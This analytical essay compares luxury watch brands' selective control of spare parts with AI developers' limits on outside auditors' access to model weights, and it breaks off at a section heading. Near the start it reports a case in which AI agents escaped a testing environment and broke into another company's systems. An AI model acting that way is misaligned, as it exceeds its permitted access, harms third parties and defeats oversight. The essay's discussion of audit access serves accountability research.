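# Watch Brands' Control of Spare Parts as a Precedent for Limiting AI Auditors' Access to Models

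## What is being compared, and what a precedent could show

Many luxury watch brands sell spare parts only to repairers they have approved. A watchmaker without that approval may know how to replace a worn part but have no way to buy a new one from the brand. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models have comparable power over outsiders who check those models for faults and dangers. An outside researcher may be allowed to type questions into a model and read its answers, but not to look at the numbers inside the model that produce them.

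No published work appears to compare watch brands' control of spare parts with limits on AI auditors' access to models, so the comparison here is original analysis. It matters because European, Swiss and American authorities have largely let the watch brands keep their control, and a developer (a company that trains an AI model and controls access to it) could cite that record when it turns an auditor away. An auditor is an outside person or body that examines a developer's models or practices and reports on them.

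Auditors can get very little access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

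### What a repairer and an auditor each need

A complete repair of a mechanical watch means taking apart its movement, the mechanism that turns the hands and powers any extra functions. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, examined such repairs for watches priced above €1,000. *CEAHR v Commission* (2017), the General Court's judgment on a complaint by repairers' associations, summarises the Commission's findings. A repairer needs spare parts, brand-specific tools, and technical information. Parts from one brand generally do not fit another's watches. Where they do, owners still prefer originals, because other parts lower the watch's value.

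Most of the Swiss brands that the Commission examined use a selective repair system, in which a manufacturer supplies parts, tools and technical information only to repairers who meet its criteria. Repairers admitted to the system are called authorised repairers, and those outside it are called independent repairers. The division is not strict, because some brands with such systems still send old watches to independent repairers.

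An AI model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients, which do not wear out as watch parts do. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, often many billions of them, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In a simple layer of a neural network, the weights *W* multiply an input *x*, and a fixed function *f* turns the result into the layer's output, *h* = *f*(*Wx*). Values such as *h*, which the model computes afresh for every query, are its activations. If *L* is a score for the model's final answer, the gradient ∂*L*/∂*W* gives the rate at which that score would change if each weight changed slightly. A similar calculation gives the gradient for the input.

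Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internals and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model, such as documentation, training data and in-house test results.

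Evaluators, the auditors who test models, often get only black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies sometimes also share the model's written-out reasoning, but commonly withhold activations, gradients and weights, and allow days rather than weeks for the work. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

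An auditor's needs match a repairer's only roughly. A brand's technical information corresponds well enough to outside-the-box information, but spare parts are a poor match for weights, because a copy of the weights lets its holder run the entire product and a gear wheel is only one component. The repairer also already has the watch, while an auditor has no copy of a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

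### Who plays which part

| | Watch repair | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | The brand | The developer |
| Who asks for it | The repairer | The auditor |
| Whom the work serves | The watch's owner | The public, including people who never use the model |
| What the work produces | A working watch | Findings about the developer's models or practices |

Independent repairers and AI auditors are both outsiders seeking access that a company controls, but they do different work. A repairer works for the owner, on a product the brand has already sold, and doesn't judge the brand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, "its development, and its behavior" against criteria set in advance, so an audit examines the developer's own decisions. A good repair reflects well on the brand, while a thorough audit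 can embarrass the company that allowed it. A brand that refuses an independent repairer is therefore turning away a possible competitor for repair income, whereas a developer that refuses an auditor may be turning away a critic.

The two cases also differ in how well the people served can judge the result. A watch owner can tell within weeks whether the watch keeps time and can switch brands for the next purchase, but members of the public have no such check on an audit. They depend on the auditor to report how much access the developer gave it, and the developer may also influence that report.

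### Two meanings of "precedent"

In law, a precedent is a ruling that binds or at least persuades later courts, while in policy discussions it is a working arrangement that others may copy. The watch brands' systems for controlling spare parts could serve as either kind of precedent, but the two kinds carry very different weight.

The watch disputes have little legal bearing on AI. They arose under competition law, and the 2017 EU judgment dealt with the narrow question of whether the Commission was entitled to reject the repairers' complaint. The Commission had rejected it because it thought it was unlikely to establish an infringement, and that a deeper investigation would take too many resources given those odds. The General Court restated that the Commission has broad discretion over which complaints to pursue, and that judges must not replace its assessment of the EU interest with their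 own. The judgment therefore does not establish that restricting parts is good policy, or even that every such restriction is lawful.

The same case shows that precedents from one trade can easily fail to apply to another. The repairers relied on earlier cases in which firms had reserved an aftermarket (the market for parts and repair after a product is sold) to themselves. The Commission answered that the watch brands had not done this, because independents who met objective criteria could join. The repairers then pointed to the car trade. The Commission called that analogy irrelevant because EU rules treat a ban on reselling parts to independents as a "hardcore" restriction for motor vehicles, but not under the general rules on supply agreements. A court has even less reason to apply a watch ruling to AI audits if a difference in the rules could defeat a comparison between two repair trades.

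Writers on AI governance usually have the practical sense in mind. Casper and colleagues recommend legal safeguards for deep audits that "have precedent in other industries with audits". *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) likewise presents third-party auditing as a solution that several other industries have adopted, in which an auditor sees restricted information and then vouches for a company's claims. A practical precedent proves that an arrangement is workable, because real firms have run it and outsiders have tolerated it. Showing that it works well for anyone besides the firm in charge takes separate evidence. Others can also copy only part of the arrangement. For example, an AI developer might borrow the idea of objective admission criteria from the watch brands and leave the rest.

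### Earlier writing on repair rights and AI

The closest existing work comes from the right-to-repair movement, and most of it opposes the kind of control watch brands have over spare parts. In *The Time Has Come to Recognize the Right to Repair*, Slover (2023) argues that manufacturers design products to be hard to diagnose and then block access to "parts, tools, and basic technical information", which lets them charge more for repairs or refuse to do them. He wants laws that require fair access.

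Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, extended the idea to AI. In the talk *Your right to repair AI systems*, Chowdhury (2024) describes farmers fighting for the right to repair their own AI-powered tractors. Chowdhury takes the consumer-electronics repair movement as a model and proposes that everyone should be able to report problems with AI systems, patch them, or even retrain them for their own purposes. This would give users a right over the tools they depend on, and retraining can require deeper access than most evaluators now get. But an auditor's job is to report on a system's maker, which a farmer who retrains a tractor's software has no obligation to do. Chowdhury's argument therefore supports opening up models in general but does not address the auditor's particular position.

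Other sources connect repair and AI more loosely. In *The Symbiotic Right to Repair an Algorithm*, a panel at the technology gathering DWeb Camp, Schlosser, Raskin and colleagues discussed how the repair movement relates to AI, and tied the question to trust and to people's say in how algorithms work. *AI Maintenance* (2023) compares the upkeep of models to car servicing, with calibration as wheel alignment and hardening against errors as winter tyres. That comparison concerns how to keep a model sound, not who may insist on looking inside it.

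American copyright law offers the most instructive case because officials considered repair and AI research in one proceeding. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, may exempt particular uses. In the 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian renewed exemptions for repairing vehicles, consumer devices and medical equipment, but refused one for researchers who wanted to test generative AI systems for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The Register acknowledged the value of such research but attributed the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms", which an exemption from section 1201 would not change.

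The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that the Copyright Office must consult, had backed both causes. In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) listed manufacturers who hinder third-party repair and software vendors who resist research that could uncover flaws as examples of the same misuse of access controls. The letter is the most direct official link between the two subjects. NTIA also wanted the AI exemption to omit a condition in the existing security research exemption, which requires researchers to work on lawfully acquired devices. That condition makes sense for equipment a researcher can acquire, such as a tractor, but makes very little sense for a model on someone else's servers.

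Despite the refusal, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the rule's clarification that the techniques of AI trustworthiness research do not violate section 1201. But permission to test a model does not include a right to access it. The legal scholar Gomulkiewicz (2023) had noted the same obstacle for repair, since software that runs in the cloud is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an outside programmer to reach. A repair exemption helps people who already have the locked object. Auditors of hosted models need the developer's cooperation, so they are more like the watchmaker who needs a part than the farmer who needs to break a software lock.

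The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new proposals into ten classes, including one for software repair, and sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence.

### Four questions that decide whether the comparison holds

Whether the watch brands' practice can justify or guide limits on AI auditors' access depends on how deep the outsider's access must go, why the maker restricts it, how independent the outsider must be, and who can review a refusal.

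Researchers disagree about how much access to a model an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, which lets auditors query a model but not inspect its internals, as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a rigorous audit. Goyal and colleagues found in simulated audits that the answer depends on the task. Deeper access mattered less than data and computing power for measuring unfairness between groups, but it was decisive for catching a developer who passed off false responses as the model's own. A developer can therefore withhold internals with little harm to the audit when queries are enough, but otherwise the auditor is in the position of a watchmaker asked to repair a movement without opening the case.

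A restriction also has to address the concern used to justify it. The watch brands' justifications included product quality, brand image, counterfeiting and the growing complexity of mechanical watches. Several of these reflect concerns about bad workmanship, which a brand can address by requiring training and proper equipment. AI developers mainly cite trade secrets and privacy, which are concerns about what information an outsider might take. Requiring auditors to be competent would leave most of these concerns unaddressed, because a skilled auditor can leak a secret as easily as an unskilled one.

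Independence matters little in watch repair, where authorised repairers often also sell the brand's watches and their repairs are no worse for it. An auditor with a similar stake in a developer's sales would have a clear conflict of interest. Even without such a stake, an audit can be compromised if the developer controls access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of HireVue, a seller of automated hiring assessments, which volunteered for an audit that covered the documentation of just one assessment and included no independent evaluation of its data or models.

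Independent repairers who lost their supply of parts could also complain to a competition authority about a refusal to supply, which is a firm's decision not to sell an input to a business that needs it. Competition law forbids such refusals only under certain conditions. The repairers' European confederation complained to the European Commission in 2004, and the Commission rejected the complaint. The General Court annulled that rejection in 2010 because the Commission had given inadequate reasons and made a clear error in defining the market. The Commission had to reconsider the complaint, and rejected it again in 2014. The process was slow, but it forced a public authority to give reasons. An auditor who wants to examine a model may have no comparable complaint, because it is not obvious that the auditor is a business in need of an input. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI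 does call for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.

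## How watch brands choose who may repair their watches

A watchmaker who wants parts from a brand with a selective repair system has to apply for them. The brand looks at the applicant's training, experience and workshop, decides which jobs the applicant may do, and sells only the parts for those jobs. Swatch Group, the Swiss owner of Omega, Longines, Tissot and many other brands, admits outside repairers who meet its criteria. Rolex once supplied parts to independent American watchmakers on strict terms, and now reserves servicing for watchmakers it has certified.

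### An application to Swatch Group

Swatch Group has run its selective repair system in the EU, the UK and Switzerland since about 2006. In *Cousins Material House Limited v The Swatch Group AG & Ors*, the English judge Green (2024) describes three levels of approval. Level 1 covers basic services such as changing a battery, and level 3 covers complex servicing and repairs. Repairers choose which level to apply for, so a shop that only changes batteries does not need the equipment to rebuild a movement.

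Applicants need training and experience. Swatch Group runs a one-year course for service watchmakers, which follows an 1,800-hour programme from the Swiss training body WOSTEP, and lists 2026 sessions in Switzerland, the United States and China. Watchmakers who trained elsewhere may face a practical test. *Watchmaker Certifications*, from the American repair firm My Jewelry Repair, describes a five-day evaluation in New York centred on one Omega movement. The firm's watchmakers passed it, trained on Omega's newer co-axial movement, and then received specialised tools from Omega. A post in the forum thread *Right to Repair Movement* describes a similar process, in which a watchmaker with the right education, experience and workshop applies, trains at Swatch, passes, and can then order nearly all parts.

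The workshop can be the expensive part of qualifying to repair a brand's watches. *Swatch Group parts policy*, by the British independent repairer WatchGuy, reproduces the list of requirements that Swatch Group's UK office sent him in 2013. The list includes a clean assembly area away from the lathe, a separate polishing room with an extractor, an ultrasonic cleaner, a water-resistance tester, timing and quartz testers, a microscope and a small fridge for oils. Omega's own tools would cost several thousand pounds more. He put the total at £35,000 because the equipment he already had came from other manufacturers.

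Swatch Group disputed this in a November 2015 letter. It wrote that it did not insist on particular makes of machine, that an established workshop would need to buy only what it lacked, and that one assessment could count for several brands. A few days later, according to WatchGuy, the employee who had sent the list confirmed by phone that all of it still applied. Both statements could be true if Swatch Group required every type of machine on the list but accepted equivalents. The £35,000 is one applicant's estimate for one workshop, and is probably high for repairers whose existing machines would pass.

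The Swiss competition commission (COMCO in French, WEKO in German) looked at the wider industry, questioning Swatch Group, Rolex, Richemont, LVMH, Audemars Piguet and Breitling, according to its French summary, COMCO's *Service Après-Vente* (2018). The full German report, WEKO's *Service Après-Vente für Uhren* (2018), blacks out which company gave which answer. One company's contract requires a clean workshop, certain equipment, either an official watchmaking diploma or enough experience, and a check of the business by other luxury brands. Another company offers free training courses and told the commission it did not want to limit the number of approved repair centres.

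Some companies admit only repairers that also sell their watches. One retailer complained to WEKO that brands then consider a shop's location, its image and the other brands it stocks, none of which shows whether its watchmaker can repair a movement. An AI developer would be using the same kind of criterion if it admitted only auditors it already did business with.

The Swiss report redacts the amounts repairers must invest to become authorised. One retailer called the investment limited, but an association of independent watchmakers said that equipping a workshop cost too much for the income repairs bring in. The General Court accepted that the investments were proportionate, noting that the same equipment can serve several brands and that national repairers' associations ask their members for similar spending.

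### What an authorised repairer gains and gives up

Brands supply parts to the repairers they admit, but often only the parts that match the repairer's level. At one company in WEKO's report, repair centres at the two lower levels can buy only the parts for those levels. At another, watchmakers must pass a course before they can buy parts for movements the brand makes itself.

Authorised repairers may also have to keep a stock of parts, maintain their equipment at their own expense, and send the brand any watch they cannot fully service. Some contracts recommend repair prices. According to the General Court, the European Commission found only indicative or maximum prices in the contracts it examined, so repairers remained free to charge less.

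The most important restriction is the ban on reselling parts to outsiders. One Swiss contract forbids repairers to swap, lend or sell parts to anyone except watch owners and other authorised repairers. Without such a ban, a single authorised repairer could supply every independent repairer in the country, and the admission criteria would have little effect.

For years, independent repairers could get Swatch Group parts through wholesalers, which the company supplied in addition to selling directly to authorised repairers. One of these wholesalers, the British family firm Cousins Material House, had bought Swatch Group parts since about 1982. Supply was less consistent elsewhere. According to a complaint by European repairers, Swatch Group still supplied Belgian repairers but refused German and Austrian ones. An American wholesaler attached the complaint to a letter in the Department of Justice's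 *Exhibit 1* (2006).

In November 2013 Swatch Group decided to stop supplying parts to wholesalers. It told the wholesaler Cousins in March 2014, and supply ended on 1 January 2016. Green records that Swatch Group invited Cousins to apply as an authorised repairer, which would have meant giving up its wholesale business. The decision made it much harder for repairers to work without authorisation. A British independent who thought the list of required equipment excessive could previously ignore it and buy from Cousins, but now had to meet the criteria, find old stock or turn the work away.

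### How Rolex narrowed access

Rolex let independent watchmakers in the US buy its parts only if they agreed not to use them in any watch with non-Rolex parts or accessories, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against Rolex Watch U.S.A. Inc* (2006). They also could not resell the parts under any circumstances or charge an "excessive markup" on parts they used in repairs. The Department alleged that these terms broke a 1960 antitrust decree, and Rolex paid $750,000 to settle.

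The rule against mixing parts gave Rolex influence over other companies' products. If an owner had fitted another company's dial, a watchmaker following the rule could not install a genuine Rolex gear in that watch.

Few American repairers seem to have had accounts even then. In a letter that the Department of Justice published, the Nevada watchmaker James Sadilek wrote that about 10% of the country's roughly 5,000 watch repairers could buy Rolex parts. He took the 5,000 from Labor Department statistics but gave no source for the 10%.

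The evidence for what happened next is mostly watchmakers' recollections. In the forum thread *The Future of Watchmaking*, a Canadian watchmaker recalls that Rolex soon told its American account holders to obtain the CW21 certificate from AWCI, the American watchmakers' trade body, by the end of 2010 or lose their accounts. The test lasted four days, and candidates paid for the test and their travel and lost a week's income. AWCI had hoped that the certificate would replace each brand's own tests, but the watchmaker recalls that only Rolex adopted it. A post in *Independent watchmakers* says the same, in such similar words that the same person may have written it.

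The American jeweller Leo Hamel advertises a watchmaker with both CW21 certification and a Rolex parts account. Its staff guide warns that an independent watchmaker with such an account is still not a "Certified Rolex Watchmaker". The account lets the watchmaker buy parts but does not make the business an authorised Rolex service centre.

According to *The Future of Watchmaking*, Rolex later closed many accounts anyway. One contributor lost an account after Rolex asked for equipment upgrades that the business could not afford. Another says a friend kept his account after a surprise inspection, so the title of a second thread, *Rolex Closes All Independent Spare Parts Accounts*, probably overstates the closures. A contributor passed on estimates of about 1,000 accounts before the closures and fewer than 100 afterwards, but called the lower figure speculative. The higher figure is twice what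 Sadilek's letter implies for 2006, so neither is reliable.

Rolex's own information sheet is better evidence of its current policy. In it, Rolex states that only Rolex-certified watchmakers may service its watches, in workshops at official retailers or its own regional offices. An eighteen-month course prepares these watchmakers to fully service its Oyster movements. The sheet does not confirm the account closures, but the policy leaves little room for independent repairers.

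Even approved repairers may have little freedom. The Canadian watchmaker says a friend who works for a Rolex retailer must order each part for a particular watch, photograph the watch, and record every replacement, down to a screw, against the watch's serial number. He also quotes a clause from Rolex's agreements that lets either side end an account at any time, without reason or notice. A repairer can work under such a clause by pleasing the brand, but an AI auditor under the same terms would risk losing access by publishing an unwelcome finding.

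### Control through trademarks

Rolex can also use trademark law against businesses that never had a parts account. On 8 June 2026, a federal court in California entered a permanent injunction against a seller that traded as Swiss Wrist. The Fashion Law's *When Does a Genuine Rolex Watch Stop Being a Genuine Rolex Watch?* (2026) reports that the injunction bars the seller from offering Rolex-branded watches with non-genuine dials, bezels, cases, movements or straps. The ban also covers watches whose genuine parts someone has altered, for example by adding diamonds.

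The two sides agreed to the injunction before a court ruled on the merits, so it is weak evidence of what trademark law requires. It also binds the seller, not owners who want a repair. But if other dealers become wary of altered watches, an owner could lose money by accepting a non-Rolex part, even when Rolex won't sell a genuine part to the owner's watchmaker.

### Do quality, complexity and counterfeiting justify the restrictions?

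Brands have an interest in good repairs because an owner whose watch stops a month after a service may blame the brand, particularly if the watchmaker seemed official. Rolex describes a full service in which the watchmaker takes the movement completely apart, inspects every component, replaces those that fall short, tests precision for at least 24 hours and checks water resistance. Rolex then guarantees the work for two years, which a brand can hardly do for a workshop it has never seen.

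The quality argument lacks evidence that authorised repairers do better work than qualified independents. The retailers that WEKO questioned, most of them approved by at least some brands, generally accepted the argument. But several said that a fully trained watchmaker could do most of the work, and one said that a good watchmaker with the right parts could match the manufacturer. Others thought brand training essential for complicated mechanisms such as the tourbillon, a rotating cage that carries the parts regulating the watch's speed. These opinions are informed, but the retailers have a commercial interest in the question.

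Until the end of 2015, authorised and independent repairers in Britain both fitted Swatch Group parts, so someone could have run a better test by comparing how often their repairs failed. The Swiss commission's survey contains no such comparison. The managing director of Cousins told WatchPro that the promised improvements in quality and turnaround had "failed to materialise", but he gave no figures either, and his firm was suing Swatch Group. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions found scant evidence for manufacturers' justifications, but it mainly covered products such as phones and cars, so it is not conclusive for mechanical watches.

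Complexity is a good reason to check a repairer's skill and to use a system of levels, since replacing a battery takes far less training than rebuilding a chronograph. It is a weaker reason for keeping simple parts from qualified people. One company told WEKO that it sells the parts for simple services to anyone with watchmaking training, and another brand said it supplied all independent watchmakers. Both practices show that a luxury brand can operate with less control. If Rolex did close the accounts of watchmakers who had passed its required test, lack of skill was probably not the reason, although poor equipment might have been in some cases.

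The argument about counterfeiting is that a genuine dial can make a fake watch more convincing, and that a repairer may pass off a copied part as an original. A brand can address both problems by imposing resale bans and serial-number records on any repairer it supplies. The General Court accepted that controlling parts could limit counterfeiting, because the repairers had produced no evidence to the contrary. But restricting genuine parts may increase demand for copies. A commenter on WatchGuy's post predicted that Asian manufacturers would supply substitutes, but offered no evidence about how many did.

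None of these reasons fully explains why Swatch Group stopped supplying wholesalers. Cousins argued in the Swiss courts that Swatch Group could have required wholesalers to sell only to authorised repairers, which would have kept the same checks on skill. A longer supply chain would have been harder to police, but that is a smaller objection than poor workmanship. The Commercial Court of Bern, which ruled for Swatch Group in 2021, said in a passage quoted by Green that excluding wholesalers can lower prices by removing "double marginalisation", meaning two successive mark-ups.

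### When cutting out a middleman lowers prices

An example shows when the Bern court's argument works. Suppose owners buy *Q* = 100 − *P* repairs at a price *P*. Each repair needs one part, which costs the brand 20 to make, and there are no other costs.

If the brand does every repair itself, its profit is (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*). Profit is highest when *P* is halfway between 20 and 100, so the brand charges 60 and sells 40 repairs.

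If the brand sells parts at a price *w* to a single repairer with no competitors, the repairer's profit is (*P* − *w*)(100 − *P*), which is highest when *P* = (100 + *w*)/2. At that price the repairer buys (100 − *w*)/2 parts. The brand therefore earns (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* = 60. The repairer adds a second mark-up and charges owners 80.

Finally, suppose the brand supplies many repairers. Competition forces them to charge only what they paid, so *P* = *w*. The brand again chooses 60, so owners pay 60.

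| Arrangement | Price of the part | Price of the repair | Repairs sold | Brand's profit | Repairers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand does all repairs | None sold | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | None |
| One repairer without competitors | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Competing repairers | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |

Removing the middle layer lowers the price from 80 to 60 if that layer is a monopolist, but leaves the price unchanged if its members compete. Likewise, cutting out wholesalers lowers prices only if they had enough market power to add a substantial mark-up.

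It is unclear whether wholesalers of Swatch Group parts had such power. Cousins told the Bern court that it was Swatch Group's only competitor in supplying those parts, which suggests that it faced little competition from other wholesalers. Swatch Group's own sales to repairers would still have limited what Cousins could charge. Cousins also said that an email from December 2011 suggested there was no double marginalisation. The figures that could have helped settle the matter never came out, because the Bern court declined to order Swatch Group to disclose its turnover from parts, the split between wholesale and direct sales, or the trend in British repair prices.

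The example also leaves out the work wholesalers do. According to Green, Cousins told the Bern court that it stocked millions of items and could supply parts for more than 200 brands, while Swatch Group supplied parts for only 17 of its own. A repairer could therefore place one order instead of many and avoid the manufacturers' minimum quantities. If the wholesaler disappears, someone else has to store the parts and handle the extra orders. Owners save the wholesaler's mark-up minus the cost of that work.

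A brand worried about excessive mark-ups can also cap them, which is a milder remedy. In the example, banning mark-ups would lower the single repairer's price to 60 without excluding anyone. Rolex's American terms included such a limit, and some European contracts set maximum repair prices.

In all three arrangements, owners pay at least 40 more than the part costs to make, because only the brand sells it and changing who carries out repairs does not reduce the brand's mark-up of 40. If several manufacturers sold interchangeable parts and repairers competed, the price would fall to 20 and owners would buy 80 repairs.

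### Does repair income explain the restrictions?

Brands may have a financial reason to shut out competing repairers. In the example, a brand earns 1,600 whether it does all the repairs or sells parts to competitors, but only because every repair needs the same part, which lets the brand collect its whole profit through the part's price. Many real repairs are mostly labour, and the same small part may go into a quick fix or a full overhaul. A brand that cannot charge several hundred francs for a tiny stem may still be able to charge that much for fitting it.

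Swissinfo's *Why Swiss watch repairs are becoming a pain* describes a retailer in Bern that used to repair a broken crown, the knob that winds and sets the watch, for about 80 Swiss francs. The retailer could no longer get the winding stem it needed, and said that customers now had to pay the brand 500 francs or more. The brand's price included a check of the whole watch, which owners had to pay for even if they wanted only the crown repaired. Another retailer told Swissinfo of customers who paid up to 1,000 francs for simple repairs after manufacturers overhauled their watches without consent.

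These anecdotes come from retailers who had lost repair work, and the Swiss watch industry's federation said it could not infer a trend from individual complaints. Some businesses in the Swiss commission's survey also said independents could work faster and more cheaply. Cousins (2025) adds that the English judge asked Swatch Group's lawyer whether it was acceptable for consumers to pay 50% more for repairs, and that the lawyer eventually said yes. The exchange does not appear in the judgment and doesn't establish that prices rose by 50%.

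Official inquiries have not made the central numbers public. WEKO collected the number of services each company performed in 2016, but blacked out the table as a business secret. It noted that the companies' answers did not show how many overhauls had been objectively necessary. It had also received complaints from owners who wanted a small repair and had to buy a complete service, but it left that practice out of its inquiry. In Bern, Cousins asked for a list of British level 3 repairers for each brand, but the court considered it unnecessary. The list would have shown how many competitors remained for complex servicing, which may be the most profitable work.

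Some evidence weighs against the income explanation. The European Commission considered watch servicing a less profitable market than car servicing, and a small share of what consumers spend. At least one company told the Swiss commission that training outsiders to repair its rarest and most complicated models would burden both sides. Repair income is a plausible motive for some restrictions, especially where qualified repairers lost access, but the public figures are too limited to show how much it mattered.

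### Why owners can be overcharged

*Luxury Watches And Spare Parts* (Graf, 2011) explains that the European Commission, in its first rejection of the repairers' complaint, relied on the argument that competition between brands should protect owners from high repair prices. If Omega's servicing is expensive, for example, a buyer can choose another make. The General Court annulled that rejection.

The argument applies better to someone choosing a new watch than to someone who already owns one. Suppose a watch is worth 4,000 francs when it runs and 2,500 francs when it doesn't. An independent repairer would fix it for 300 francs but cannot get the part. The owner is better off paying the brand any amount below 1,500 francs than leaving the watch broken. Selling it does not help, because an informed buyer will deduct the brand's repair price from the offer.

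A brand that raises its repair prices earns more from existing owners but may lose future sales. One retailer told Swissinfo that several customers had decided against buying another Breitling for this reason, and WatchGuy urged readers to ask, before they buy, whether a brand supplies parts to independent repairers. The threat of lost sales is weak if few buyers ask, or if they care much more about the watch than about a service bill several years away. It is weaker still when a brand has many old watches in use for each new one it sells, which is likely because watches can last for generations.

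Buyers also cannot take into account a repair policy that a brand adopts after they buy. A British customer who bought a Swatch Group watch in 2005 could expect a local watchmaker to get parts from a wholesaler. By the time the watch needed its second or third service, the wholesaler might have had none to sell.

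## How courts and regulators judged the refusal to supply parts

Independent repairers challenged the brands' refusals before the European Commission and the EU's General Court, and a wholesaler challenged them before Swiss and English courts. The challengers won once, in 2010, when the General Court made the Commission reconsider a complaint it had rejected. In the United States, the Department of Justice made Rolex pay for the terms on which it had sold parts, then supported ending the decree that forbade those terms. None of these decisions directly settles whether a brand may refuse to supply parts to a qualified independent repairer, because each decided a narrower question.

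### The European complaint, 2004 to 2017

The European Confederation of Watch Repairers' Associations (CEAHR) represented nine national associations from eight EU countries. On 20 July 2004 it complained to the European Commission about Swatch Group, Richemont, LVMH, Rolex, Audemars Piguet and Patek Philippe. It alleged that the companies had coordinated their refusals to supply parts, which would break Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It also alleged that they had abused a dominant position, which Article 102 forbids even when a firm acts alone. A firm is dominant if it is strong enough to act largely without regard to its competitors and customers.

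The trade magazine JCK reported that, according to the complaint, the refusals began in 2002 and most of the parts were unavailable elsewhere. CEAHR later presented refusal letters from as early as 1996.

The Commission rejected the complaint on 10 July 2008 for lack of sufficient EU interest. It thought the complaint concerned, at most, a small market segment, and it treated watch repair as part of the luxury watch market. An authority that looks only at watch sales can easily miss a brand's control over its own parts.

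On 15 December 2010 the General Court annulled the Commission's rejection of CEAHR's complaint. It found that the Commission had not considered everything CEAHR submitted, had not justified its view that the market was small, and had clearly erred by examining repair and watch sales together. The Commission had to reconsider the complaint, but the ruling did not require any brand to sell parts.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings in August 2011 and added more companies, including Breitling. *Case AT.39097*, the Commission's public statement on closing the investigation, names France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK as the main countries concerned. In its second decision, on 29 July 2014, the Commission accepted much more of the repairers' case. It now treated each brand's parts as a separate market and could not rule out that the brands were dominant in those markets. It still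 rejected the complaint because it thought an infringement was unlikely and further investigation would take disproportionate resources.

CEAHR went back to the General Court, where Swatch Group, LVMH and Rolex joined the case on the Commission's side. Cousins, the British wholesaler that was about to lose its supply of Swatch Group parts, asked to join on CEAHR's side, but the court refused. On 23 October 2017, in case T-712/14, the General Court dismissed all six of CEAHR's arguments and ordered it to pay the costs of the Commission and the three watch companies.

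### When a selective repair system is lawful

A selective repair system rests on agreements between a brand and its authorised repairers, so it has to satisfy Article 101. The General Court borrowed its test from cases about selective distribution, in which a manufacturer sells only through shops it approves. The test has four steps:

1. The brand chooses repairers by objective criteria that concern quality, such as training and equipment.
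2. It sets the same criteria for every applicant and applies them without discrimination.
3. The product needs such a system to preserve its quality and ensure its proper use.
4. The criteria go no further than necessary.

A system that meets all four conditions falls outside the prohibition in Article 101.

CEAHR objected to the test, arguing that rules for choosing shops should not govern repair, which is a separate market. The objection is reasonable because an owner cannot switch brands as easily as a shopper can. In response, the General Court cited *Metro*, a 1986 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, observed that advanced consumer goods may need specially adapted after-sales service. The General Court reasoned that if after-sales service can be part of a lawful distribution system, the same conditions can apply to repair.

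CEAHR also wanted a fifth condition, that a system be lawful only if enough competition remained within the brand or from other brands. The court replied that the existing conditions were sufficient.

CEAHR then argued that the watch brands failed the test anyway:

| Condition | CEAHR's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The product needs the system | Watches are not especially complex, and the system does little against counterfeiting | CEAHR gave no evidence for either claim, and the Commission had no duty to consult an expert |
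| No discrimination | Each brand demands its own investment, and the required skills exceed what most repairs need | These are objective criteria, linked to the system's purpose |
| No stricter than necessary | Old and simple watches do not justify such demands | Requirements already vary with the watch and the type of repair |

The court's answer on discrimination is thin because it did not explore how an objective equipment rule can still burden a one-person workshop far more than a large retailer.

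CEAHR weakened its own case on the cost of becoming an authorised repairer. It told the Commission during the inquiry that the number of authorised repairers was high and growing, but argued in court that there were very few. The court took the earlier statement as a sign that the brands did not demand excessive investment.

### Quality could justify the restriction, but prestige could not

The brands had also defended their systems as a way to protect their image. The Commission accepted this defence, but the General Court rejected it, citing *Pierre Fabre*, a 2011 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that maintaining a prestigious image is not a legitimate aim for restricting competition. The General Court still upheld the Commission's decision because the decision also relied on quality, which the court said "may, in itself, justify such a restriction".

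On this reasoning, a brand has to connect each criterion to repair quality. It can easily justify requiring clean workbenches, but would find it difficult to defend a rule about a shop's location or the other brands in its window, which one Swiss retailer had complained about.

Six weeks later, in *Coty*, the Court of Justice accepted that preserving a luxury image can justify selective distribution, and let a supplier of luxury cosmetics stop approved retailers from selling on outside online marketplaces. The law firm CMS's *Confirmation de la légitimité des réseaux de réparation sélective* discusses the two judgments together. *Coty* makes the General Court's October 2017 rejection of prestige less secure, but it concerned the setting in which customers buy new goods. Repair workshops affect a brand's image much less because few customers ever see them.

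### When a refusal to supply is an abuse

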